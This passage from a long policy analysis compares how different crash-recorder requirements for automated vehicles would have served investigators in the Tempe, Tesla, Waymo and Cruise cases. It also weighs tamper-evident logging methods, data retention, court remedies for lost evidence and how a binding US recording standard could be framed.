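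The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. Stopping from 72 km/h within Uber's braking limits takes about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software placed the "bicycle" in the next lane, so it could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, too close to stop. If it had started braking then, within the same limits but without the one-second delay, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With the same maximum braking, those two changes would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

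### What each record would have kept at Tempe

An ordinary EDR might have saved no data, because the airbags did not fire and the car lost only about 3 km/h in the 0.7 seconds after the impact, far short of the federal trigger of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds. But Volvo's control modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data, which the NTSB used to check Uber's figures for the car's movement.

The ADS slowed the car from 72 to 63 km/h for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Even a complete EDR file could have misled investigators, because it would have shown the car slowing before the impact, which looks like a late, weak reaction to the pedestrian.

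The UN's time-stamped events would have shown that somebody switched the ADS on 19 minutes before the crash. The next relevant entries would have been the alert, the employee's steering and, if the car detected it, the collision. All three happened within 0.2 seconds, so a clock that records whole seconds would probably have given them the same time. The employee's steering switched off the ADS 0.02 seconds before the impact. Read literally, the log would show that a person was driving when the car hit the pedestrian, although the employee had been in control for only the last 35 centimetres. A law that assigns liability by who was driving would need to allow for such late takeovers.

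TRL's list would have done much better. It covers what the ADS detected and how the vehicle moved, and TRL advised keeping up to 10 seconds of data from before the trigger. An investigator would have seen that the system detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact and did not brake for it. If the record included each object's class, it would also have shown the changing labels. This would be enough to conclude that the ADS had performed badly. But TRL proposed no data from the planning stage, so the record would not show the one-second delay or the planned right turn. The vehicle began slowing for that turn at about the time the software settled on "bicycle", so an investigator could easily have mistaken the slowing for a response to that classification.

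Camera images, which the UN drafters made mandatory in 2026, could have led someone relying on them alone to conclude that nobody had a fair chance to see the pedestrian. In the video the NTSB describes from both forward-facing cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested.

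Uber kept a very full log, and its software would hand control back to the employee if something went wrong with data recording. The company gave the NTSB data for the whole 39-minute drive and played back the sensor and movement data for the last few seconds. The NTSB describes this as a playback of recorded information, not as a re-run of the crash software on its original inputs. Investigators did not need a re-run, because they could explain the software's part from the logged labels, predicted paths and plans, together with Uber's account of its design rules. The data that mattered most were short labels and numbers, which take up almost no storage space.

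Even with the log, a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the employee took the wheel.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and a full software log would also have omitted the evidence for this. That evidence came from an inward-facing camera in a separate fleet-monitoring system, which showed that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, including from six seconds until one second before the impact. TRL's list is better on this point because it includes the status of the person operating the vehicle.

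The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its employees, which investigators can establish only from company documents and interviews. Uber had decided that Volvo's emergency braking would switch off whenever the ADS was on, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so the Volvo module that would have recorded the braking system's operation held no data on it. Volvo simulated what would have happened with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The data on TRL's list would probably have been enough for this simulation, which needed the car's position and speed and a good estimate of her path.

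### Two Teslas under driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but in both crashes the driver had to supervise it at all times. That made it a driver assistance system, not an ADS, so the UN recorder rules for automated driving would not have covered it. The crashes are still useful for testing the lists of required records, because investigators had to work out what the software had done.

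#### Williston

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer at 119 km/h, killing the Tesla's driver. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car had no EDR, and the law did not require one. The car stored its own data, though, and Tesla gave investigators 53 variables covering the previous 42 hours. These showed that the driver had neither braked nor steered to avoid the lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

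The data contained no sign that the system had identified the lorry. Only raw sensor data could show whether the sensors missed the trailer or the software discarded what they detected. The car's memory card held camera images, but they came from an unrelated earlier event. The NTSB instead explained the failure by the fact that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. Some driving data from the lorry's engine controller was also unavailable because someone moved the lorry the day after the crash.

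An EDR file would have shown a car at a steady speed with no braking. The UN's events would have added that the automation was on and, if they covered Autopilot's warnings, that it had repeatedly warned the driver to hold the wheel. TRL's list would have contained no lorry, which is informative only if you know one was there, as everyone did in this case. Images would probably have been the most useful addition, since it was daylight and the NTSB found that either driver could have seen the other in time to act.

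#### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from a log that the car wrote continuously to a memory card. Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before impact, into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit lane. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h the driver had set. The driver, who had most likely been playing a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered.

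The car had an EDR, but its data did not show whether Autopilot was on. A five-second file would also have started 0.9 seconds after the car began to steer left. An investigator with only that file would have seen a car speed up towards a barrier without braking, and might have suspected that the driver had fallen asleep or crashed on purpose. The UN's events would have corrected this by showing that the automation was on and that the driver had not overridden it. TRL's list would probably have added that the system had not detected the barrier.

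Investigators had Tesla's log but never established exactly why Autopilot steered left. The lane marking was worn, and bright sun was shining towards the camera. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost the lane line, or had found a stronger one on the far side of the triangle. A record of the lane lines that the software detected, together with the camera images, would probably have settled the question.

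### Robotaxis and school buses

One current federal investigation of driverless vehicles involves no crash. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents came after that date. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

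Most recorders would have saved nothing useful. There was no impact to trigger an EDR or a collision-triggered recording. A robotaxi that passes a bus smoothly makes no emergency manoeuvre, so the UN's events would show only that the ADS was on, which nobody disputes. Chen and Hynd want near misses recorded, but a car that doesn't detect that it should have stopped will not detect a near miss either.

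International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the central question as whether the software fix was effective. To answer it, NHTSA needs to know which software version each car was running and why it passed the school bus. The car may not have detected the stop arm, it may have detected the arm and wrongly decided it could proceed, or a remote employee may have told it to go. A full software log would show which of these happened, but only if the company had kept the log for that stretch of driving.

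### The four cases compared

| | Ordinary EDR | UN time-stamped events | TRL's list | Full software log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Perhaps no file; otherwise a slight slowing that looks like a reaction | ADS on, then a person in control for the last 0.02 seconds | Early detection and no braking for her; not the reason | The software's errors, but not the employee's inattention |
| Williston | None fitted; otherwise steady speed and no braking | Automation on | No lorry detected | Whether the sensors picked up the lorry |
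| Mountain View | Acceleration and no braking; nothing on Autopilot | Automation on, no override | Probably also that the system missed the barrier | Probably why it steered left |
| School buses | No file | ADS on | Probably no file | Why the car went past, if the company kept the data |

The full-log entries for Williston and Mountain View are partly guesses, because Tesla's logs contained less than a full software log would.

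The UN's events are enough to answer the question they were designed for in every case, although the answer at Tempe needs careful interpretation. TRL's list is usually enough to show that the automation performed badly, but not why. The ordinary EDR is the weakest record and would have misled investigators in two cases.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB first recommended recorder requirements for light vehicles in 1997. After Williston it turned to automation, and judged the 15 elements in the federal EDR rule "inadequate to comprehend even the simplest questions" about who or what was in control. In September 2017 the NTSB made three requests:

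- The Department of Transportation should define the data needed to understand automated control systems involved in a crash, including whether the system was in control and how often and how long it acted.
- NHTSA should use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles with such systems, and the data should be readily available to both agencies.
- NHTSA should set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the distance driven with the systems on.

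The department had still not replied when the NTSB reported on the Mountain View crash in February 2020. NHTSA had said it was talking to SAE and that voluntary compliance was the best approach until the industry agreed on standard data elements. The NTSB marked all three recommendations "Open—Unacceptable Response". In a letter to NHTSA a year later, NTSB (2021) listed the first two with the same status.

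NHTSA's standing order on crash reports has since met part of the third request, but no federal rule has met the first two. NHTSA's condition now looks like a weaker reason to wait, because in 2021 SAE published a standard for an ADS data logger that includes a minimum list of data. Manufacturers may not all agree with that list, but NHTSA could have proposed it and asked for objections.

The recommendations would not have solved the whole problem even if the government had adopted them. They emphasise who was in control and what control actions the system took, so a minimal version would have left out the system's changing object labels in the Tempe crash. The 2021 letter goes further and criticises EDR data in recent cases for not covering object detection and classification.

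### The case for a short list

Supporters of a short list can reply that it is meant only to show whether the automation was on and whether its response looks wrong, so that investigators know whether to look further. The manufacturer's logs can then show the cause. On this view, it would be wasteful to make every car store a full log for the few crashes that need one.

The Tempe crash shows that this can work. TRL's list would have given investigators ample reason to ask Uber for more, and Uber had the data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, shows that representatives of Uber and Volvo were in the group that examined the driving system. They could explain design rules that no log contains.

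But this argument holds only if the short list is enough to flag the right crashes. At Tempe, a record of only who was driving would have shown a person in control at the end. At Mountain View, an ordinary EDR file would have suggested human error. A police officer with either record might well have closed the case. To be useful for screening, a short list needs at least the control history, the detected objects and some images.

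It also assumes that the manufacturer kept the data that explains the crash. Tesla's log was not enough to explain the steering at Mountain View. Uber had reasons to store a great deal of data, because it was running a test fleet and its engineers regularly reviewed recordings to improve the software. A company selling finished cars has fewer reasons to do so. The NTSB found that the amount and availability of recorded data varied widely between manufacturers.

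Few people can get the help that the NTSB got. Between May 2016 and March 2019 it investigated only four crashes of partially automated vehicles, according to its 2021 letter. Federal law bars using its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so an injured person who sues must obtain the manufacturer's logs separately, which is possible only if the company recorded and kept them.

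## How can an outsider tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

The company that built or operates an autonomous vehicle usually holds the vehicle's log, and may be a defendant after a crash. Even if the law lists exactly what to record, an outsider has to find out whether the company has handed over everything and whether anyone has changed it. In two recent cases, a vehicle recorded good evidence but the company failed to give investigators a full account of it.

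### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

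Cruise had all of this on video. The next morning its staff described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play the video, but technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy the same day, then filed a written report that left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that a second report, on 11 October, left it out too. The first report to describe the dragging came on 3 November.

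The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services, waited longer for the video. A member of its staff stated in a sworn declaration that Cruise phoned on 3 October to say that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but did not offer any footage (CPUC, 2023). Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, declared that the video arrived on 19 October in response to a formal request. Cruise's employees, however, recalled that the commission had declined the full video, according to Luu's outline of a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

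The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the 3 October briefings. The firm also criticised Cruise for preferring to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024). Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That charge concerned the written report, not the briefings, so it does not directly contradict the firm's finding.

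Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. It also paid the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Losing its permits probably cost it far more. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without drivers, partly for misrepresenting safety information.

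Nobody accused Cruise of altering the video, so protection against tampering would not have helped. NHTSA learned from watching the video that Cruise's written account omitted the dragging, according to a statement quoted by SFist (2024). With only the written account, it would have learned of the dragging a month later, if at all.

Cruise had also recorded more than the law required. California's rule requires no data from after a collision, so a car that stored only the legal minimum would have had no record of the dragging. The UN's seven seconds of images after the trigger would have shown the dragging only if the car had started moving again within that time.

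### The missing Tesla file

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A dispute like the one over Autopilot's data could easily arise with a robotaxi, even though Autopilot is not an ADS.

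According to the Washington Post's account of the trial evidence, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a single file of video and vehicle data, within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers asked for the Autopilot data, and for years Tesla told the lawyers that it could not find the file.

The lawyers' experts eventually copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. With help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, they found traces of the upload, including the file's name and its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Tesla then found the file on its own server. It said it had not known it had the data and denied hiding anything, though its lawyer conceded that the company had been clumsy.

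The plaintiffs used the recovered file to argue that the software had detected the parked car and a person beside it and had neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Tesla cited the file's accelerator data as proof that McGee was driving.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

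The plaintiffs succeeded because the car's computer still existed and a few traces had survived the deletion. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would have a harder time, because the company would own both the car and the server.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Cruise's omissions broke NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS, or a level 2 system such as Autopilot, was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report within five days if the crash:

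- killed anyone or sent anyone to hospital
- involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- set off an airbag
- led to a vehicle being towed, if an ADS was involved

Most lesser ADS crashes that damage property go into monthly reports. Under the older version, Cruise had one day to file its first report.

The definition of a crash covers more events than any recorder's trigger does. A vehicle counts as involved if someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact, even if the two vehicles never touched. The company must report the crash once it hears of the allegation from any source, including the press. In the hypothetical case of the robotaxi that changes lanes in front of a motorcyclist, the company would have to report the crash once it heard the motorcyclist's complaint, even though the taxi's recorder had saved nothing.

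NHTSA's order requires a company to complete a form with a written account of the crash, but it does not require a recorder or set how long the company must keep its data. The company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the account from the public as confidential business information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which covers the version before the latest amendment, explains that a field on data availability records whether sources such as EDR data, data sent by the car over a network, or video exist. A tick for "video" could mean a complete recording or a short, blurred clip.

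Some commenters asked NHTSA to verify the reports independently. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that requirements such as "cryptographic audit ledgers" fell outside the scope of incident reporting. It also argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it does not rely on them alone because it can investigate further. This is a fair defence for an early-warning system expected to receive about 9,600 reports a year. The penalties are also substantial, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. But a follow-up investigation still depends on the company having kept its log unaltered.

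### Making changes detectable

*In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) proposes a recorder that lets only authorised people read its data (confidentiality), reveals any change to the data (integrity) and keeps the data accessible when someone needs it (availability). Most cryptographic methods protect integrity, but Cruise's omissions and Tesla's missing file were mainly failures of availability and candour.

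#### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest, such as the checksum in the Tesla case. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest.

A recorder can use digests to chain its entries together. If eₖ is the latest entry and H is the hash function, the recorder computes

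hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Each digest therefore depends on its own entry and all earlier ones. Suppose a log contains three entries, "pedestrian detected", "brakes commanded" and "impact". If someone changes the detection time to make the ADS look quicker, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃. An investigator who knows the original h₃ can recompute the chain and find the mismatch.

An investigator who has only the log can't tell whether it is complete and unaltered, because whoever edited it could have recomputed all the digests. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain. If Cruise's car had kept a hash-chained log and someone had deleted everything after the first stop, the remaining entries would have passed the check.

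#### Signatures made inside the vehicle

A security chip in the vehicle can hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The chip uses this key to sign the latest digest together with a counter that can only go up. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because only the chip can produce a valid signature, a thief, mechanic or owner who edits the file cannot sign the new version. An investigator who reads the counter from the chip can also tell whether the log stops too early.

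The signature proves that a particular chip signed a particular digest, but not that the log entries are true. The manufacturer writes the software that supplies the chip with data, so it could supply false data. It could also sign a rewritten log if it kept a copy of the key when it made the chip, or if it can still send the chip new data to sign. Having the chip generate its own key prevents the manufacturer from keeping a copy, but not from sending the chip new data.

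#### Copies held by someone else

The vehicle can send its latest digest to an independent body, such as a regulator or an insurer, once a second. The digests total 1.8 megabytes over a 16-hour day, and the recipient cannot work out the contents of the log from them. After a crash, the recipient can confirm that the log is the same one that existed when a given digest was sent. This works even if the manufacturer controls the key and tries to change the log.

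Entries made after the last digest arrived remain unprotected, which matters if the crash cuts the connection or happens in a tunnel. Nobody can reconstruct a log from its digest, so a digest can prove that a file once existed but can't help anyone recover it. In the Tesla case, the checksum could show whether the file Tesla produced was the one the car had uploaded, but the plaintiffs still needed Tesla to produce it. To guard against deletion, an independent body has to hold a full copy, which would take up about 112 megabytes per crash in the earlier example of compressed video.

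### PeerReview

PeerReview, a method that Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, checks how machines behave as well as what they record. It was designed for networks of computers that do not trust one another, and works as follows:

1. Each machine keeps a hash chain of every message it sends or receives.
2. Each message carries a signed digest of the sender's log, which commits the sender to its whole history up to that point. The receiver returns a signed acknowledgement.
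3. Other machines, called witnesses, collect these digests and regularly ask for the log itself. If the log does not match a digest that the machine signed, the witness has proof of tampering that anyone can check. The same applies if the machine has shown different versions of its log to different machines.
4. The witness then runs its own copy of the software on the logged inputs, starting from a snapshot, and compares the outputs with those in the log. A mismatch proves that the machine did not run the software it was supposed to run.

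If a machine does not answer, the witnesses treat it as suspect until it does. As long as every machine has at least one honest witness, the witnesses will eventually detect any misbehaviour that affects an honest machine, and nobody can produce proof against a machine that behaved correctly.

In a car, the planner and the brake controller could play these roles. Suppose the planner sent its brake command late and someone deleted that command from the planner's log. The brake controller would still hold the message, with the planner's signature and a digest that the shortened log no longer matches. This protection is weak if one company controls both computers, because it could rewrite both logs. The brake controller would have to come from a separate supplier that has its own key and perhaps an incentive to avoid blame.

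Step 4 requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and an ADS often does not do this without special measures. A witness outside the car would also need all the raw sensor signals, which are far too much data to send continuously. An investigator could more realistically act as the witness after a crash. If rerunning the software on the logged inputs reproduces the logged commands exactly, the log is unlikely to be missing an input that affected those commands. This is one of the few positive tests of completeness, though it covers only what the software received.

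The table sets out which problems each method can reveal. Each column assumes a hash-chained log.

| Problem | Hash chain alone | Signed in the vehicle | Digests held by a third party | PeerReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits the log | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer rewrites the log | No | Only if it can't use the key | Yes, up to the last digest sent | Yes, if another company controls a witness |
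| Someone deletes the last entries | No | Yes, if the chip's counter survives | Yes, up to the last digest sent | Yes, for messages another machine received |
| A sensor supplies false readings | No | No | No | No |
| The recorder never stored a fact | No | No | No | Only if the gap makes the replay differ |

Entries that were never recorded are the hardest problem to fix, because cryptography can only protect entries that exist. A log that shows no pedestrian does not prove that the road was empty. An outsider who suspects an omission has to look for evidence from a source the company does not control, such as a street camera, another car, a witness or, as at Tempe, the carmaker's own modules.

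### Blockchain recorders

A blockchain is a hash chain that many parties hold and extend together, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) describes a crash recorder based on this principle. The cars in a crash send a short-range radio request to those nearby, and all of them broadcast their locations, recorder data and digests over the mobile network. "Verifier" cars from elsewhere in the same mobile phone cell check that each car's data match its digest. If enough verifiers agree, say three out of four, they sign a new block and send it to the DMV, which keeps it permanently.

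The best idea in the design is to check a car's log against measurements from nearby cars. If a car records its own speed as 20 mph but three others measure it going faster, an investigator would have good reason to suspect its speed sensor. This check does not need a blockchain, because the other cars could send their signed data straight to the DMV.

The verifiers add much less, because they check only that the data match the digest. A car that falsified its data before computing the digest would pass. The verifiers are also a doubtful safeguard in a city where one company runs much of the equipped fleet. If a company controls a share p of the eligible cars and the system picks four at random, the chance that the company controls at least three is

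4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

which is 0.4% when p is 10% and 31% when p is half. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers partly by a reputation score, which might make this better or worse.

The scheme relies on the DMV, although it is presented as working without a central authority. Cars must register with the DMV, and investigators read the finished records from the DMV's copy. If people already trust the DMV to keep the records, a car could get most of the same protection by sending it a signed digest, without other people's cars having to vote.

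The volume of data is another obstacle. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) gives data rates of 20 to 40 megabytes a second for cameras and 10 to 70 for lidar. At the upper end, 14 seconds of camera and lidar data comes to 1.5 gigabytes, which would take about four minutes to upload at 50 megabits a second. The network would then have to send it to every verifier. A practical version would have to broadcast only digests, or an EDR's few kilobytes of data, which would not explain why an ADS failed.

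The scheme is weakest on quiet roads. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if no other equipped cars were in range, the crashed car's own recorder would be the only evidence. If there were verifiers but no witnesses, as might have happened at Tempe, the block would contain only what the crashed car supplied. Broadcasting each car's location to strangers would also be hard to reconcile with European privacy law. The 2018 paper analysed possible attacks but left testing for later. The United States has since decided to phase out the type of short-range radio the scheme relied on.

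### How long data lasts, and who can read it

An outsider can check a log only if the company still has it. A robotaxi company has little reason to keep footage of an uneventful trip, and an injured person may not find a lawyer for months. Legal retention periods can also end before the right to sue does. In Germany, the retention period for cars with a driver and the time limit for claims are both three years, but the time limit usually starts at the end of the year in which the claim arose. After a crash in January 2027, the data could be deleted in January 2030, eleven months before the claim expires.

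California's three-year retention period is longer than the two years adults normally have to sue over an injury, but an injured child's two years start at 18. A ten-year-old hit by a robotaxi could sue at 19, six years after the company was free to delete the sensor data. A regulator could close this gap cheaply by requiring companies to keep the data for any crash that injured someone until all claims have expired.

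Access has to include the ability to interpret the data. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case had the car's computer but needed a specialist to interpret its memory. Neither the reading tool the US requires for EDRs nor the public interface in the UN's draft guidance would explain a manufacturer's internal codes. If a log records that an object changed from class 7 to class 3, an outsider needs to know what the classes mean and, as at Tempe, how the software treated each one.

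If a company offers its own viewing software, an outsider should also get the underlying file and check its digest, because a viewer can leave things out. A video assembled from nine camera views, like the one Cruise showed regulators, is convenient to watch but contains only what the company selected from the car's recordings.

### What courts can do about lost evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. It applies when a party should have preserved data for a current or foreseeable lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the party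 that lost it, or decide the case against it, only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the data.

This test is hard for an injured person to meet. A serious crash gives a company reason to expect a lawsuit, but in the hypothetical case of the motorcyclist who falls without touching the taxi, the company could overwrite the data before it heard of the crash, and Rule 37(e) would offer no remedy. Because Tesla's file turned up, it did not count as lost, and a judge would have had to address the delay under other disclosure rules. A company also faces no penalty under Rule 37(e) for building a car that never recorded the data.

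European law will soon be tougher on manufacturers that withhold evidence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person has a plausible claim. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer hid anything deliberately, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

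Under the directive, courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, include products that lack legally required logging equipment. A manufacturer could therefore lose a case because it left out a required recorder. The presumption depends on what the law requires, so a car that stored everything on the required list would not trigger it, even if the list was inadequate.

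## How could a binding rule guarantee sufficient logs?

NHTSA could not have made the 2016 sentence a binding safety standard just by copying it into a rule. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*, every federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable, serve vehicle safety and be written in "objective terms". Since December 2015, the same section has barred the government from enforcing its own safety guidelines, so a company that ignored the 2016 guidance faced no penalty unless it also broke a law, standard or regulation.

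### What a US safety standard must satisfy

A federal appeals court explained what makes a standard "objective" in Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, a 1972 case about an early airbag standard. NHTSA measured compliance with a crash test dummy, but the dummy's specification left the stiffness of its neck, chest and head fairly open. Two dummies that both met the specification could give very different readings in the same crash, so the court struck down that part of the standard. It held that a test must produce identical results when repeated exactly, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not opinion.

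"All information relevant to the event" fails this test. Suppose a recorder keeps the ADS's list of detected objects but not the raw lidar signals. Inspectors might disagree about whether the lidar signals are relevant, and no instrument could settle the disagreement. US manufacturers also certify their own vehicles before sale, when no crash has happened to determine which information is relevant. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. One judge in the Chrysler case, dissenting in part, thought that "objective" need only mean "measurable", but the phrase fails that test too because relevance has no unit of measurement.

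The court gave NHTSA more latitude on what is practicable. It held that the agency may require technology that does not yet exist, as long as it does not demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business. NHTSA therefore made a policy choice when it kept its 2006 rule for ordinary recorders close to what manufacturers already stored. The agency could require an ADS to log the order in which its programs read their messages, even if no company does so today. But the court also held that NHTSA must supply the means of testing rather than leave manufacturers to invent it.

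The safety requirement may be harder to meet, because a recorder does not prevent the crash it records. NHTSA would have to argue that better evidence leads to repairs and recalls. According to NHTSA, following up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, which gives this argument some support. A standard justified mainly as a way to help injured people prove their claims would be easier to challenge.

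NHTSA could avoid part of this difficulty by issuing an ordinary regulation instead of a safety standard, as it did for event data recorders with Part 563, because the three statutory tests apply to safety standards. A company fined under a vague regulation could still argue that it had no fair notice of what the rule required. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' US trade group, argues that a regulation is also a better fit for duties to document and report. However, breaking such a regulation does not automatically lead to a recall.

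### List, outcome or test

A rule could list the data elements that every vehicle must store. This is the easiest kind of rule to state objectively, but a file with every listed element may still lack the data needed to explain the crash.

A rule could instead require an outcome, such as "an investigator must be able to reconstruct the crash from the log". This would cover new designs and unforeseen crashes, and let engineers choose how to comply. However, nobody could check compliance before a crash, and two investigators might disagree afterwards. The Alliance has made similar complaints about GTR 26, the UN's global regulation on automated driving. It objects to the requirement that an ADS drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", because nobody has defined that baseline, and to a ban on causing collisions, because no driving system can avoid every one. An outcome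 rule for logs would have both problems, because "reconstruct" is vague and a fire can destroy any recorder.

The remaining option is to test the vehicle, which passes if a laboratory, using only the log, can answer fixed questions about staged events to within stated tolerances. The test is objective and measures what the regulator cares about. But it offers little assurance about events unlike the staged ones, and it costs far more than checking a file.

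These approaches work best together. Inspectors could check any vehicle on the road against the list, and the test would show whether the list is long enough. The rule would state the outcome as its purpose. Nobody could enforce the outcome by itself, but it would guide later changes to the list and the test.

### Testing a log against staged events

No regulator appears to run such a test, but it could work as follows:

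1. The regulator publishes the questions and a tolerance for each, such as impact speed to within 2 km/h, the time of the first brake command to within 0.05 seconds, and who was in control, with no margin for error.
2. Testers pick a scene at random from a published catalogue and run the vehicle through it on a closed track, using soft dummies. In some runs they plant a fault, such as a lidar tilted by one degree, brakes that respond 100 milliseconds late or a bad instruction from the control centre.
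3. As soon as the run ends, the vehicle sends a digest of its log to the laboratory, and the testers copy the log itself. The manufacturer has no chance to edit it.
4. A laboratory that did not see the run answers the questions from the log, the vehicle's documentation and an archived copy of its software. It reconstructs the movements, and re-executes the software if a question concerns the ADS's decisions.
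5. The testers compare the answers with a reference record from separate instruments.

The laboratory should give each answer as a range, from the lowest value a to the highest value b that fit the log. If δ is the tolerance and r is the value in the reference record, the run passes on that question when

b − a ≤ δ and a ≤ r ≤ b

with a small allowance for error in the reference instruments. The condition on the width puts the definition of a sufficient log into practice, because it fails any log that leaves more than one answer open. The condition on r catches logs that are precise but wrong, for instance because the speed sensor reads 10% low.

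Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its ADS commands braking. The brakes take 0.15 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared over the last 12 metres. The car hits the dummy at 18 km/h, 1.42 seconds after the command. If the log includes the time of the command, the laboratory might report that the impact came 1.41 to 1.43 seconds later, which passes. If the log holds only the car's speed, the laboratory can work out when the car began to slow, but not when the ADS gave the command. Brakes of this type might take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to respond, so the laboratory would have to report 1.37 to 1.57 seconds. That range includes the true value but is four times wider than the tolerance, so the log fails. If the laboratory could report a single best guess instead of a range, the log might pass by luck.

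#### Where the reference record comes from

NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it is already researching part of the equipment, independent "ground-truth trip recorders" for light and heavy vehicles. It is also studying augmented reality, in which a real vehicle on a track responds to virtual objects. This would make it safe to stage a child running into the road, but the vehicle's raw sensor signals of the child would be artificial, so these tests would provide little evidence of whether the log keeps real signals.

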